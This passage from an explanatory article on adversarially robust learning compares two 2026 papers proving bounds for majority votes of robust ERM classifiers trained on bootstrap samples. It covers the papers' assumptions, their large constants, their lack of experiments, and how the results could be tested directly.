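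| Runs of RERM | $n^d$ | $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ | $d^*+\log(n/\delta)$ for each of about $3n/4$ prefixes |

The September method has the simpler proof, but its practical version needs many more training runs because it builds a separate vote for each initial part of the data.

Neither 2026 paper relies on tolerance, which earlier work had used to make the problem easier. With tolerance, the attacker may move an input by a distance $r$, but the learner only has to match the best classifier's performance against perturbations of a slightly larger distance, $(1+\gamma)r$. Hanneke and Shaeiri assume $\gamma = 0$, so the learner and the best classifier face the same perturbations. Montasser points out that earlier bounds with tolerance grew with the dimension of the input, whereas the new bound does not.

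Hanneke and Shaeiri also identify classes for which one classifier can replace the whole vote. In these classes, there is always a classifier that agrees with the majority wherever the disagreeing minority is small enough. The defender then runs only one classifier at prediction time, but needs more training data and must still train the ensemble.

### What the proofs do not cover

Both proofs assume exact RERM. The leave-one-out step and the counting argument work only if every classifier is right at all perturbations of its training examples or, when $R^\star$ is above zero, makes as few such errors as possible. Adversarial training only approximates this. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks improves robust accuracy on new data. They suggest that it might reduce robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training lowers the robust loss on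 the training data but worsens robustness on new data.

The theorems do not cover ordinarily trained members, because an ordinary network can label a training image correctly and still misclassify a perturbation of it. If one perturbation fools most of the members, including those that trained on the image, then omitting the image from some samples does not explain the errors, and neither proof gives a bound. The 2026 results therefore do not support the 2017 proposal to bag ordinary networks.

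An ordinary training method can be used to build a robust classifier, but not by bagging alone. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) gives a procedure that calls an ordinary learner repeatedly. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of allowed perturbations per example, and the paper proves that this dependence is unavoidable. With a budget of 8/255 and 8-bit pixel values, a CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ allowed perturbations, whose natural logarithm is about 8,700.

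Neither 2026 algorithm uses Gaussian noise. Training with noise also does not meet their central assumption, because it does not guarantee that the classifier will label every perturbation of a training image correctly.

The constants are also far too large for the bounds to be informative for deep networks. Multiplying out the factors in Montasser's proof gives a robust error bound of roughly $32{,}000\,cd/n$, plus a term for the confidence level. Even if $c$ were 1, the bound for a training set the size of MNIST's, 60,000 examples, would exceed 100% for any class with $d \ge 2$. The idealised vote of Hanneke and Shaeiri has a much smaller constant, but with 60,000 examples its bound also exceeds 100% once $d$ is above about 1,000. Deep networks have millions of weights and generally a VC dimension at least that large. The methods might still work better in practice than these worst-case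 bounds.

Neither paper reports experiments. Both results are recent, and Montasser discloses using ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs. Two different arguments lead to the same bound for the zero-error case, which is some reassurance that it is correct, but the lower bound on training runs has only one proof so far.

In the closest experiment, Grefenstette and colleagues tested two networks that were adversarially trained separately, but they did not resample the data, and the theorem requires far more than two networks. A direct test would adversarially train each member of an ensemble on its own bootstrap sample, train an equally large ensemble on the full data, and compare the two ensembles' votes under an adaptive attack.
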